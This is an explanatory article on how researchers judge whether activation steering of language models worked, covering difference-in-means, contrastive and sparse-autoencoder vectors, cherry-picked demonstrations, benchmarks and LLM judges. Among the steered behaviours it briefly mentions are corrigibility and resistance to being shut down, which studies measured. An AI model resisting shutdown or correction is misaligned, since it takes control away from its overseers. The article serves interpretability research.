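# How to tell whether steering a language model worked

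## What is steering, and what does it mean to say that it worked?

Activation steering, or steering for short, changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining the model or changing the user's request. An engineer adds a fixed list of numbers at a chosen point partway through the computation, and the rest of the computation then continues as usual. Researchers have used steering to make models flatter users less, refuse more requests, or return repeatedly to a particular subject.

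It is easy to produce a striking demonstration of steering but harder to evaluate whether steering worked, because "worked" can mean several things, and good evidence that it worked in one sense can be nearly worthless as evidence that it worked in another.

### What happens inside the model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token from that token's list and the lists of the tokens before it, and adds the update to the token's list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token that could come next, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

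The lists are long. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation; Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used it and three models of similar size to find out how much steering a model can take. It helps to think of an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Much work on steering starts from what Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe as the linear representation hypothesis: neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in that space. If this is roughly right, then pushing an activation along the direction for a concept should push the text towards the concept. The push is one line of arithmetic:

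h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model has computed, v is the steering vector, α (alpha) is the steering strength, and h' is what the next layer receives in place of h. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

The equation doesn't specify which tokens to steer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, so that the model processes the question without steering. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, applies steering to the question as well, and warns that this may change how the model processes it.

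### A steering vector worked out by hand

In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers instead of 4,096. We take three texts about the Forth Bridge, the railway bridge near Edinburgh, and three about other things, and write down one activation for each text.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the bridge | (4, 1) | (5, 3) | (6, 2) | (5, 2) |
| About other things | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |

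Subtracting one mean from the other gives the difference-in-means vector v = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). Suppose the model is halfway through a pasta recipe and its current activation is h = (2, 2).

At α = 0.5, h' = (2, 2) + (1.5, 0.5) = (3.5, 2.5).

At α = 2, h' = (2, 2) + (6, 2) = (8, 4).

The weaker push ends up between the two groups of texts. The stronger one ends up beyond all six examples in both coordinates, so the later layers receive an input unlike any of them. Anthropic raises this possibility for real models, where adding a constant may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

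Another problem with the toy vector v is that its second coordinate is 1, not 0. Perhaps the first coordinate tracks the bridge and the second tracks a chatty tone that the bridge texts happened to share. Averaging can't separate the two, so steering with v adds some of both.

A value of α also means little on its own, because doubling v and halving α leaves αv unchanged. Raj therefore reports the length of αv as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. The two pushes above are about 0.56 and 2.24 times as long as the single activation (2, 2).

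### Where steering vectors come from

Difference-in-means is the most widely used method, according to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026). It produces a candidate vector for every layer and token position, so researchers have to choose one. Pham, Do and colleagues note in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) that researchers who choose by hand often take the candidate with the strongest or most interpretable effect. This is sensible engineering, but it makes for a poor measurement if the examples used to choose the vector are also used as evidence that it works.

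Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, uses closely matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. The vector is the average difference in activation at that letter, over hundreds of pairs. This is still a difference of two means, but the pairing holds the question constant, so differences between questions cancel out.

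A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. People or another model label each feature after training by inspecting the texts on which it is most active. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 were active on the average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the features may not capture much of what the model computes.

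Learned vectors come from training. An optimiser adjusts v, with the model's weights fixed, until the steered model gives high probability to example answers that contain the concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 500 concepts, tests a plain version of this method and the paper's own variant, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it. This kind of training uses feedback from the model's output. A difference-in-means vector is computed only from how activations differ between two sets of texts, so the effect of adding it to the model's activations is unknown until it is tested.

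### Six things "it worked" can mean

Someone who reports a success with any of these vectors could be claiming that:

1. the target concept or behaviour appears more often;
2. the text stays fluent and answers the request;
3. the model's other abilities and behaviours survive;
4. the effect comes from this direction, and from the meaning on its label;
5. the effect holds on new prompts and in free writing;
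6. steering does the job better than a prompt, or than fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights), would.

Suppose a team wants an assistant to bring up the Forth Bridge. They build a vector, set α high and send a hundred ordinary requests. With steering, 97 replies mention the bridge, compared with one without it. But the reply to a request about pasta repeats "the Bridge the Forth Bridge of the Bridge" in a loop, and most of the others are no better. If the team only counts mentions, they won't notice that the replies are unusable.

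Steering too strongly is a common cause of failure. Wu and colleagues found that relevance to the request fell steadily as strength rose, for every steering method they tested, and Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of their multipliers because larger ones made the text worse. Steered text can also be readable without properly answering the request. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a public demonstration in which a model steered with the bridge feature would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when a user asked how to spend $10.

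So the team turns α down. The pasta recipe is now a proper recipe that ends by suggesting dinner with a view of the bridge. The assistant's arithmetic has got worse, but nobody has checked it. Raj's results show how easily this happens. He chose steering strengths that kept the losses on three standard benchmarks within a fixed limit, then ran tests he hadn't used to choose them. With a limit of 3 percentage points, accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by 10.24 points on average, though the drop was clearly distinguishable from noise in only 14 of the 56 conditions.

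Suppose instead that the model's arithmetic doesn't get worse, and neither does anything else the team thinks to test. The team may still be wrong about what the vector represents. If all the bridge texts came from travel guides, v may point towards Scottish travel writing, which mentions the bridge anyway, and a vector built from texts about Edinburgh Castle might produce just as many bridges. This is why researchers compare a steering vector with matched controls, which are other vectors that share some property with it, such as length.

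*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested CAA vectors meant to make models stick to the facts when a user is mistaken. It turned 64 facts into pairs of prompts, one with a mistaken user and one with a correct user, and scored two models in two ways each. Steering improved the score with the mistaken user in all four combinations, but lowered the score with the correct user in three of them. In those three, steering seems to have made the model contradict users more rather than stick to the facts. However, human raters who read the models' written answers found real factual correction in one of the two models.

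Suppose the vector does represent the bridge. The team tested it only in English, on questions about holidays and on a quiz where the model picks between the bridge and a museum. The effect may vanish when the model writes a cover letter, or it may persist in Korean while the rest of the answer becomes incoherent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result similar to the Korean case, using difference-in-means vectors in a small Gemma model. Steering raised the concept score, on a scale from 0 to 2, by 0.31 both in English and on average across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, but the loss in relevance was 0.27 in English and averaged 0.61 in the other four languages.

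A vector that steers a model's answers to two-option questions can fail to steer its free writing. Raj selected vectors for hallucination (making up facts) by their effect on two-option questions. In free writing, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4.

The last possibility is that all of this holds, but the team could have got the same result by typing "mention the Forth Bridge in every reply" at the top of the conversation. Wu and colleagues rated methods on an overall score from 0 to 2 that combines concept, relevance and fluency. Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1 and 0.239 for difference-in-means. Yang and colleagues, who tested a wider set of methods and side effects, found no activation steering method that produced a stronger effect than their main prompting baseline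 without doing more damage elsewhere. Steering can still add something to a prompt. Panickssery and colleagues measured corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept being changed. In the larger Llama 2 model they tested, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) brought the score to 0.79, and adding the steering vector raised it to 0.93.

### A tool or a test

The six claims are in this order for convenience, and a later one can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, a vector could outperform every prompt anyone has tried and still not represent the concept it is labeled with.

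That may be tolerable for someone who wants a practical control. An operator who steers a customer-service model away from flattery needs readable answers, intact abilities, an effect that lasts on real traffic, and some advantage over asking the model not to flatter. Knowing what the vector represents matters mainly because it helps predict how the model will behave in untested cases.

A researcher who steers to learn what a direction represents can work with a partly broken model, provided the damage doesn't itself explain the result. It also doesn't matter whether a prompt would have worked better. The whole experiment is a test of the claim about meaning, which the operator could almost skip. Templeton and colleagues split that claim in two: when a feature is active, the concept should be present in the text, and altering the feature should produce relevant behaviour.

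A direction that detects a concept well isn't guaranteed to make a model produce it, or vice versa. Wu and colleagues tested linear probes, which are directions trained to tell texts with a concept from texts without it. The probes ranked a text containing the concept above one lacking it about 94% of the time, almost the same as ReFT-r1. As steering vectors, probes of the same kind scored 0.098 out of 2, less than a fifth of ReFT-r1's score.

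Some uses of steering need to meet both standards. For example, an auditor might steer a hiring model along a "gender" direction to see whether its decisions change. If steering garbles the output, the decisions are meaningless. If the direction also represents tone or seniority, the auditor hasn't measured sensitivity to gender alone.

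## How much did striking examples shape beliefs about steering?

Steering became known through a handful of sample outputs that researchers published between May 2023 and May 2024. Most of these researchers also took measurements, which often showed a smaller or messier effect than the samples suggested. We know some of the samples were the best of several attempts because the people who chose them said so. It is much harder to show that the samples changed anyone's beliefs about steering.

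### Love, hate and weddings

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which builds a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. To make a "love" vector, they ran GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then gave the model the opening "I hate you because". Without steering, it went on to call the reader disgusting, but with steering it continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

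The work first came out in May 2023 as a long blog post with many examples like this one and some measurements. The team later announced the paper in *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, describing it as a write-up of the same work with a few systematic tests added.

Turner's team was unusually open about how it chose its examples. In the blog post, the love example was the best of 30 attempts. The team wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity, and thought three attempts would have been enough if it had allowed swearing. For the other examples, it took the best of three. The paper's main table of examples also uses the best of three. The team disclosed in the paper that it tried different pairs of prompts until it found some that worked, and that it left out one of its 12 favourite vectors because the first three outputs were unimpressive.

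The post also reported failures. The team spent an hour trying to find a vector that made the model speak French, without success. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced rather unloving text, and a wedding vector at a strength of 100 made the model write in fragments. The team also conceded that some of the successful demonstrations had probably damaged the model's abilities, since they used strengths above the level where the team's measurements began to show damage.

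The paper's numbers support its wedding examples. At the best layer, more than 90% of steered outputs contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. Vectors for other topics, each made from a single word, raised the share of outputs about the topic by 5 to 20 percentage points, except for art.

The contrast is greater for sentiment. In one test in the 2024 version of the paper, a model had to continue a negative film review in a positive way. OPT, an open model from Meta, did so 44.5% of the time without steering and 56.4% with it. Llama 3 8B went from 41.7% to 66.9%. When measured, then, the kind of change shown in the hate-to-love example was a gain of about 12 percentage points for one model and about 25 for the other. Steering also made the text more than twice as unpredictable to another language model, which the team used as a sign of lost fluency. The love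 example used a different model and prompt, so we can't use these figures to work out how often it succeeds, but they give a better idea of what a user could expect. The team also checked the wedding vector for side effects and found a negligible change in factual knowledge, but did not test reasoning.

Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published a paper on representation engineering, a wider family of methods for studying and altering a model's internal representations. Turner and colleagues credit the paper with a range of techniques for deriving and applying steering vectors.

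The paper that introduced CAA at the end of 2023, by Panickssery and colleagues, relied less on sample outputs. Panickssery and colleagues measured how much steering changed the probability of the answer that shows a behaviour on two-option questions, and had a language model rate the steered model's written answers. The question for this paper is whether its numbers measured the right thing, which critics took up in 2024.

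### The Golden Gate Bridge

On 23 May 2024, two days after releasing *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up online for 24 hours, where anyone could talk to it. When a user asked for a love story, it might write about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and distinguished it from a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a bridge.

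The announcement contained no measurements, either of how often the model mentioned the bridge or of what else had changed, although it warned that the model might behave in unexpected or jarring ways. The word "precise" was therefore based only on the engineers having changed one feature, which doesn't show whether the effects on behaviour were equally narrow.

This was still better evidence than a table of examples in one respect. Anthropic chose the feature and the steering strength, but it couldn't pick the best of 30 replies, because the public typed the prompts and saw every reply.

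### How much can selection do?

Suppose a steering vector produces an impressive output 10% of the time. The probability that 20 independent tries all fail is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

A reader who sees only the best of the 20 can't distinguish this vector from one that works every time.

Researchers can also choose the feature, the strength and the prompt. Ten features, five strengths and ten prompts make 500 combinations. If we take one output from each, and only 1% of outputs are impressive, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The true figure could be a good deal lower because the outputs aren't independent, since a feature that works on one prompt will tend to work on others. But a large enough search will often find an impressive output.

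If researchers disclose how they searched, we can use their results to estimate how often steering worked. Turner's team found that 11 of its 12 vectors gave a good enough result in three tries. If each output has the same chance p of being good, the best of three is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^3. Setting this equal to 11/12 gives p ≈ 0.56, so these vectors probably worked more than half the time. That estimate is generous, because the team had already searched for prompt pairs that worked and was judging its own outputs, but it is still well above the 10% in the example above.

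The best-of-30 love example is much weaker evidence, because an output with a 1-in-30 chance of appearing on each try has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 30 tries.

### What a demonstration is good for

Demonstrations are still useful because a single output can prove that something is possible, however many attempts it took, as long as the unsteered model would almost never have produced it. Before 2023 it wasn't obvious that one could subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", add the result partway through the model's processing of an unrelated prompt, and get readable English. Turner and colleagues wrote that they were surprised it worked, since nobody had trained the model on activations altered this way.

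Reading outputs can also reveal problems that a score misses. In a discussion of *Experiments in evaluating steering vectors*, an early attempt to score them, a commenter pointed out that some strongly steered text was no longer connected to the prompt. After an opening about science as an antidote to superstition, the model wrote that it wasn't a wedding expert and then, a sentence later, that it was. This text would still score well on a count of wedding words.

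Anthropic wrote that examples such as the bridge led it to hypothesise that feature steering might be a promising way to change a model's outputs in specific, interpretable ways. It published a test of that hypothesis five months after the public demonstration.

### Anthropic's test of its own hypothesis

The team tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and political views, each at nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range it described as arbitrary. It checked for lost capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. It checked for changes in bias with BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

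Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to MMLU accuracy for any of the 29 features. Beyond that range accuracy fell sharply, and PubMedQA showed much the same pattern. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) illustrates the decline with the prompt "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at a strength of 5, it wrote "she" and added a note about male nurses. At 12, it started talking about women in elementary teaching and began to make grammatical errors.

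Within the usable range, some features did what their labels suggested. Moving the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. A feature for left-wing ideologies reduced that share by 47 points.

Other results were harder to predict. Over the same range, the "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, though its label might suggest that it reduces bias. The pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers increased them by only 3.9. Someone choosing between these features by label to change the model's answers on immigration would have picked the weaker one.

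Anthropic labels each feature by the kind of text that activates it, but says there is no inherent reason why adding the feature should produce more text of that kind.

The most encouraging result was that two features, labelled neutrality and multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, steering with the multiple perspectives feature cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on the BBQ questions. The overall bias score fell by only about 3%.

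Prompting can have off-target effects too. Durmus and colleagues also tried prompts that gave the model an opinion on abortion, and then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the prompt made it generally supportive of abortion rights, and 51.45% when the prompt made it generally opposed. Perhaps the model has learned that these opinions go together in people, in which case any method of changing one might change the other.

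The experiment covered only 29 features out of millions, relied on multiple-choice questions, and drew only ten samples per question, which made small effects hard to detect. Its results don't contradict the bridge demonstration, where one feature clearly could take over a model's replies. They are evidence against the more ambitious hope that an engineer can predict from a feature's label what turning it up will do. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study from the following month, similarly reports that steering a model to refuse requests also lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning.

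### Pres and colleagues' four requirements

Also in October 2024, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that researchers had relied mainly on subjective demonstrations instead of objective measurements. This is a little unfair to Turner and Panickssery, who both reported plenty of numbers. In fact, much of the paper is a criticism of those numbers. It proposes four requirements for an evaluation:

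1. It should test open-ended writing, in a setting close to the intended use.
2. It should consider how probable the model found its words, as well as which words it produced.
3. It should allow comparisons between different behaviours.
4. It should compare the steered model with an informative baseline, such as the same model without steering.

The paper supports the first two with examples of its own, both using CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat. In one, the researchers steered the model towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to make it speak more formally. It agreed when they offered two options, but when they removed the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

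In the other, they steered the model towards myopia, meaning a preference for immediate rewards, and offered it a car now or a better one in a year. Steering seemed to have failed because the model chose to wait, but at the point of choosing it gave "latter" and "immediate" the same probability, 0.39, so another run could easily have gone the other way. Without steering, none of its ten most likely words was myopic.

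Each example uses only one prompt, so together they are poor evidence of how often these things happen. But they do prove that success on a two-option question doesn't guarantee success in free writing, and that a single output can hide a real effect.

For their main test, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts, one that matched the target behaviour and one that opposed it. They then measured the probability the model assigned to each continuation, with and without steering. Ideally, steering makes the matching text more likely and the opposing text less likely. The table shows the average changes, on a normalised logarithmic scale, for the hardest quarter of cases, which are the matching texts that were least likely without steering and the opposing texts that were most likely. Inference-time intervention (ITI), in the first row, is another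 steering method, which shifts selected components of the model along a direction associated with truthful statements.

| Method and target | Change for matching text | Change for opposing text |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, towards truthfulness | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| CAA, away from hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| CAA, towards hallucination | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| CAA, towards corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| CAA, towards myopia | −0.02 | −0.05 |

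ITI made the matching text more likely and the opposing text less likely. The CAA vectors for corrigibility and myopia also made the opposing text less likely, but they made the matching text slightly less likely too. Pres and colleagues conclude that CAA performs worse than earlier work reported.

In every row, the gap between the two texts moved in the right direction, so all five interventions helped somewhat if we only care which of two answers the model prefers. A two-option question measures roughly this preference, which may be why CAA looked better in earlier tests. But if we want the model to become more likely to write something corrigible, the corrigibility vector failed on these cases.

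The new test isn't quite free writing either, because Llama 2 scored text that GPT-4 had written and might never produce anything like it. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore only partly meets their first requirement.

### Recommendations, and what came of them

Around the same time, researchers from University College London and the Krueger AI Safety Lab in Cambridge, where Pres had done this work, reviewed the evidence that steering is unreliable and made four recommendations. The evidence included Tan and colleagues' finding that the effect of a CAA vector varies greatly between inputs, and Cooper Stickland and colleagues' estimate that steering could damage answers to complex questions as much as halving the computing power used to train the model.

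They wanted a theory of when and why steering works, shared benchmarks with more realistic tasks such as long conversations, and more effort to find and publish cases where methods fail. They asked researchers to report any damage to a model's performance, for instance by running small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring perplexity on high-quality text. They also suggested looking beyond methods that assume each concept is a single direction.

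Researchers have since made the most visible progress on shared benchmarks, such as the one by Wu and colleagues, and on reporting damage from steering, as Raj and Yang and colleagues did. A theory that predicts which concepts will steer well is harder to find.

### Did the examples change anyone's mind?

Some of the best evidence that examples affected beliefs comes from Anthropic's first-hand reports. When it announced Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic wrote that being able to find and alter features within Claude made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work. It also credited its early examples with suggesting that steering might be useful. But the people making these reports had seen the rest of the research, and they went on to test whether steering was useful and published mixed results.

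At least one reader of Turner's original blog post put a number on its effect, commenting that it had lowered their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by about 1%. They explained that the team had proved it could make a model do a wide variety of interesting things. That sounds like a response to the examples, but it is one person's reaction, and the post also contained measurements. Later that month, the same reader partly reversed their view, deciding that training models on human feedback was the more impressive achievement. Another commenter worried that the post would mislead people into thinking the approach was new, when researchers had been doing similar things with image models for years.

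The reception of Golden Gate Claude is better evidence that people noticed it than that it changed their beliefs about steering. The software developer Simon Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird" and shared its suggestion that he name a pet pelican Golden Gate. The listing for a 2024 episode of the technology podcast Hard Fork, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check*, called the experiment "a major breakthrough" in understanding language models. That description probably influenced what some listeners thought, but the listing doesn't show how many of them worked on steering or whether they believed it.

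*Bias mitigation in language models by steering features*, a forum post, is a slightly better clue. It says that feature steering "has proven to be an effective tool" for changing behaviour in specific ways, and cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet. This claim is more confident than Anthropic's measurements justify. Even so, the belief may have come from reading the full research paper, or it may have already been there and needed a citation.

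Better evidence would require asking researchers what they expected from steering before and after they saw a demonstration, and nobody seems to have done so. The comparison would be especially difficult for Golden Gate Claude, because many researchers would have had only two days between the paper and the demo.

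## How can you tell whether the target concept is in the text?

Measuring the effect of steering requires checking many ordinary outputs, not just a few striking ones. Wu and colleagues ran ten requests at 14 steering strengths for each of 500 concepts, which makes 70,000 replies for each steering method at each layer. That is too many for people to read, so researchers use a detector, which is any procedure that takes a text and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict on whether the target concept is present.

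A detector can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a text without the concept that it flags anyway, and a false negative is a text with the concept that it misses. Suppose a detector flags a share s of the texts that contain the concept and a share f of the texts that don't. If the concept is really in a share p of the texts, the share that the detector flags is

sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose 90% of the texts that contain the concept are labeled as containing it (s = 0.9), and so are 10% of the texts that don't (f = 0.1). A vector that raises the true share from 10% to 60% will then seem to raise it from 18% to 58%, so the labeling errors shrink the effect from 50 points to 40. In general, if steering doesn't change s or f, the apparent change is the true change multiplied by s − f, which means the errors can't create an effect where there is none.

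Steering often changes a detector's false-positive rate because it changes the text the detector has to assess. If a detector catches 90% of the texts that contain the concept, and the true share of such texts stays at 10%, a rise in the false-positive rate from 10% to 40% increases the flagged share from 18% to 45%. A vector that did nothing useful then appears to have gained 27 points. A detector's average accuracy therefore matters less than which kinds of text it misclassifies and whether steering produces more of them.

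### Counting words

The simplest method is to list words related to the concept and count the replies that contain at least one of them, as Turner and colleagues did for weddings. This takes almost no work, gives the same answer every time, and can be checked by hand. But if a team wants an assistant to bring up the Forth Bridge and searches for the word "bridge", it would wrongly count a reply about the card game and miss one that recommends a trip to see the red railway crossing at Queensferry.

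Word lists detect topics tolerably well but behaviours badly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) steered 11 models towards various concepts and listed some of the words that became most likely under extremely strong steering. For joy, the list includes "happiness" and "laughter", which would make a decent detector. For lying, it includes "thieves", "absurd" and "truth". A detector that looks for those words would wrongly flag a sermon about truth, and would miss a lie such as "I was born on the moon", which contains none of them.

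### Classifiers and embeddings

A trained classifier learns what to look for from labelled examples. Toxicity is the standard case, because people have already labelled large collections of online comments as toxic or not. A classifier trained on these comments can estimate the probability that a new text is toxic. The researcher runs every steered reply through the classifier and reports the average probability, or the share of replies above a cut-off. Typical errors are flagging a news report that quotes an insult to condemn it (a false positive) and missing a calm, well-spelled paragraph arguing that some group shouldn't be allowed to vote (a false negative).

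Most concepts have no such collection of labels, so Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write examples. Their test set included hard negatives, which are texts that use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. The reply about the card game might be a hard negative for the Forth Bridge.

One of the classifiers tested, called bag-of-words, uses only the number of times each word appears, with a learned weight for each word. Yet it ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 91% of the time, compared with 93% for an LLM judge.

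That could mean that counting words is nearly as good as reading the text. Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that text from language models has statistical quirks that a word counter can exploit. Their training set makes this easy, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the texts that contained the concept and the model they planned to steer wrote all those that didn't. A classifier could therefore learn to tell the two models apart, and only the hard negatives in the test set, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, would lower its score.

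Embedding similarity needs no labelled examples. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The researcher embeds the steered reply and a description of the concept, then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

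This method may well catch "the railway crossing at Queensferry", which shares no words with "Forth Bridge". But it is also likely to place "flattery won't help you, so here is what's wrong with your essay" close to "flattery", although the sentence is the opposite of flattering. One sentence about the bridge at the end of a long pasta recipe may barely change the list of numbers for the whole text. The score has no natural cut-off, so the researcher needs some reliably labelled texts to set one.

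### Detectors that share the vector's mistakes

A steering vector can also be used as a detector. In the worked example from the first section, the bridge vector was v = (3, 1). We can score any activation by its dot product with v, which is three times the first number plus the second. The bridge texts average 17 and the others average 7, so the midpoint, 12, is a sensible cut-off. The activation from the pasta recipe, (2, 2), scores 8, which correctly puts it with the other texts.

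After steering at α = 2, the activation is (8, 4) and its score is 28. Of that, 20 comes from steering itself, which always adds α(v·v) to the score, whatever the model writes. The detector's score would therefore indicate success even if the model wrote gibberish.

A fairer version runs the finished text through the model again with steering switched off. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, did this for five behaviours in three models and checked the scores against independent labels. On two-option questions, where the label is the answer the model chose, the scores agreed almost perfectly with the labels for three behaviours, with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the other two, sycophancy and resistance to being shut down, the correlation was 0.30 or less. In free writing, agreement varied widely between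 behaviours and models. So this detector sometimes works, but to find out when, researchers need the independent labels it was meant to replace.

Switching steering off also doesn't correct mistakes in the vector. We suspected that the second coordinate in the example tracked a chatty tone. A text at (3, 4) is no more about the bridge than one of the ordinary texts, but it is chattier than all six examples. It scores 13, so the detector wrongly flags it. A separate classifier trained on the same six texts could make the same mistake.

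A flaw in the example texts can badly affect a steering vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten concepts from a balanced set of texts, and again from a set in which about 90% of the texts came from one group of topics. With the unbalanced set, a vector closely related to the difference-in-means vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction of the over-represented topic, and its overall steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. The fall was visible because the scores came from an LLM judge that hadn't learned from those texts. A classifier trained on the unbalanced set could easily have learned the topic as well as the concept, and might have scored the steered text higher for containing that topic.

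Even an LLM judge can be biased if the same model wrote the examples used to build the steering vector. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to write the examples and to rate the steered replies. Taimeskhanov and colleagues likewise used Gemma 3 12B both to write texts expressing each concept and to judge whether steered replies expressed it. If Gemma associates evil with bad weather, the vector may pick up that association, and the judge may then give higher scores to replies that show it.

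### Three questions instead of one

LLM judges can correctly handle paraphrases, quotations and denials, which simpler detectors get wrong. They also work for any concept that someone can describe. But each rating requires a call to another model and depends on how the question is worded.

Several later studies use all or part of Wu and colleagues' rubric, in which the judge gives each reply three ratings, each on a scale of 0, 1 or 2 and each in a separate call.

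| Rating | What the judge sees | What it should ignore | What earns a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | The concept and the reply | Grammar and logical coherence | The concept is fully and naturally part of the reply |
| Instruction | The request and the reply | Grammar, coherence and informativeness | The topic of the reply is clearly and directly related to the request |
| Fluency | The reply only | Completeness, relevance and informativeness | The language is almost perfect |

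A concept score of 1 means the concept is there, but only minimally or awkwardly. In every call, the judge writes a short explanation before it gives a number, which worked much better in preliminary experiments than asking for the number alone.

Wu and colleagues also tried a single prompt that gave the judge the request, the concept and the reply together. They found it ineffective because the judge usually ignored a missing concept if the reply followed the request, so an excellent pasta recipe that never mentioned a bridge would have scored well. They added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected fragments that related to both the concept and the request. They combine the three ratings using the harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low.

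Separate calls also leave out information that might affect the judge's ratings. The call that rates the concept doesn't include the user's request, and no call includes the method that produced the reply or the strength of the steering.

The concept rating still depends partly on the quality of the writing. The judge has to disregard grammar and coherence, but can only give a 2 if the concept fits in naturally. Two reasonable judges could disagree about a reply that mentions the bridge in every sentence but does so clumsily. Wu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini at its default setting, which has some randomness, so the same reply can get different ratings on different runs.

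The concept labels also come from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and some are much harder to apply than others. Most people could decide whether a text contains "references to rental services and associated equipment". But "statements about the nature and condition of entities" describes almost any paragraph, and no judge can rate it consistently without inventing a narrower meaning.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange put on their posts, such as "baseball". Scores rose for both SAE steering and prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen concluded that the labels being easier for the judge to interpret couldn't explain the whole improvement. It may still explain some of it, so concept scores from studies with different kinds of labels aren't directly comparable.

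### Where judges have gone wrong

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how often a concept appeared in replies as they increased the steering strength. Their theory predicted an S-shaped curve, but when they steered a small Gemma model towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and then rose again. They read the replies and found that the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil.

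They had told the judge that any word linked to the concept was enough for a yes, even if the text made no sense, so counting "cold" was an understandable mistake. Most of the early rise disappeared when they rewrote the question to require that malicious harm or cruelty be the dominant meaning, and added examples of sad and wintry words that shouldn't count.

Weak steering seems to have made the text gloomier and led the judge to score the gloomy text as evil, which is the problem described by the formula at the start of this section. The team noticed only because it hadn't expected the curve to dip. Testing a single strength wouldn't have shown the dip. The team wrote the new question after reading these replies, so a fair test of that question would need new replies.

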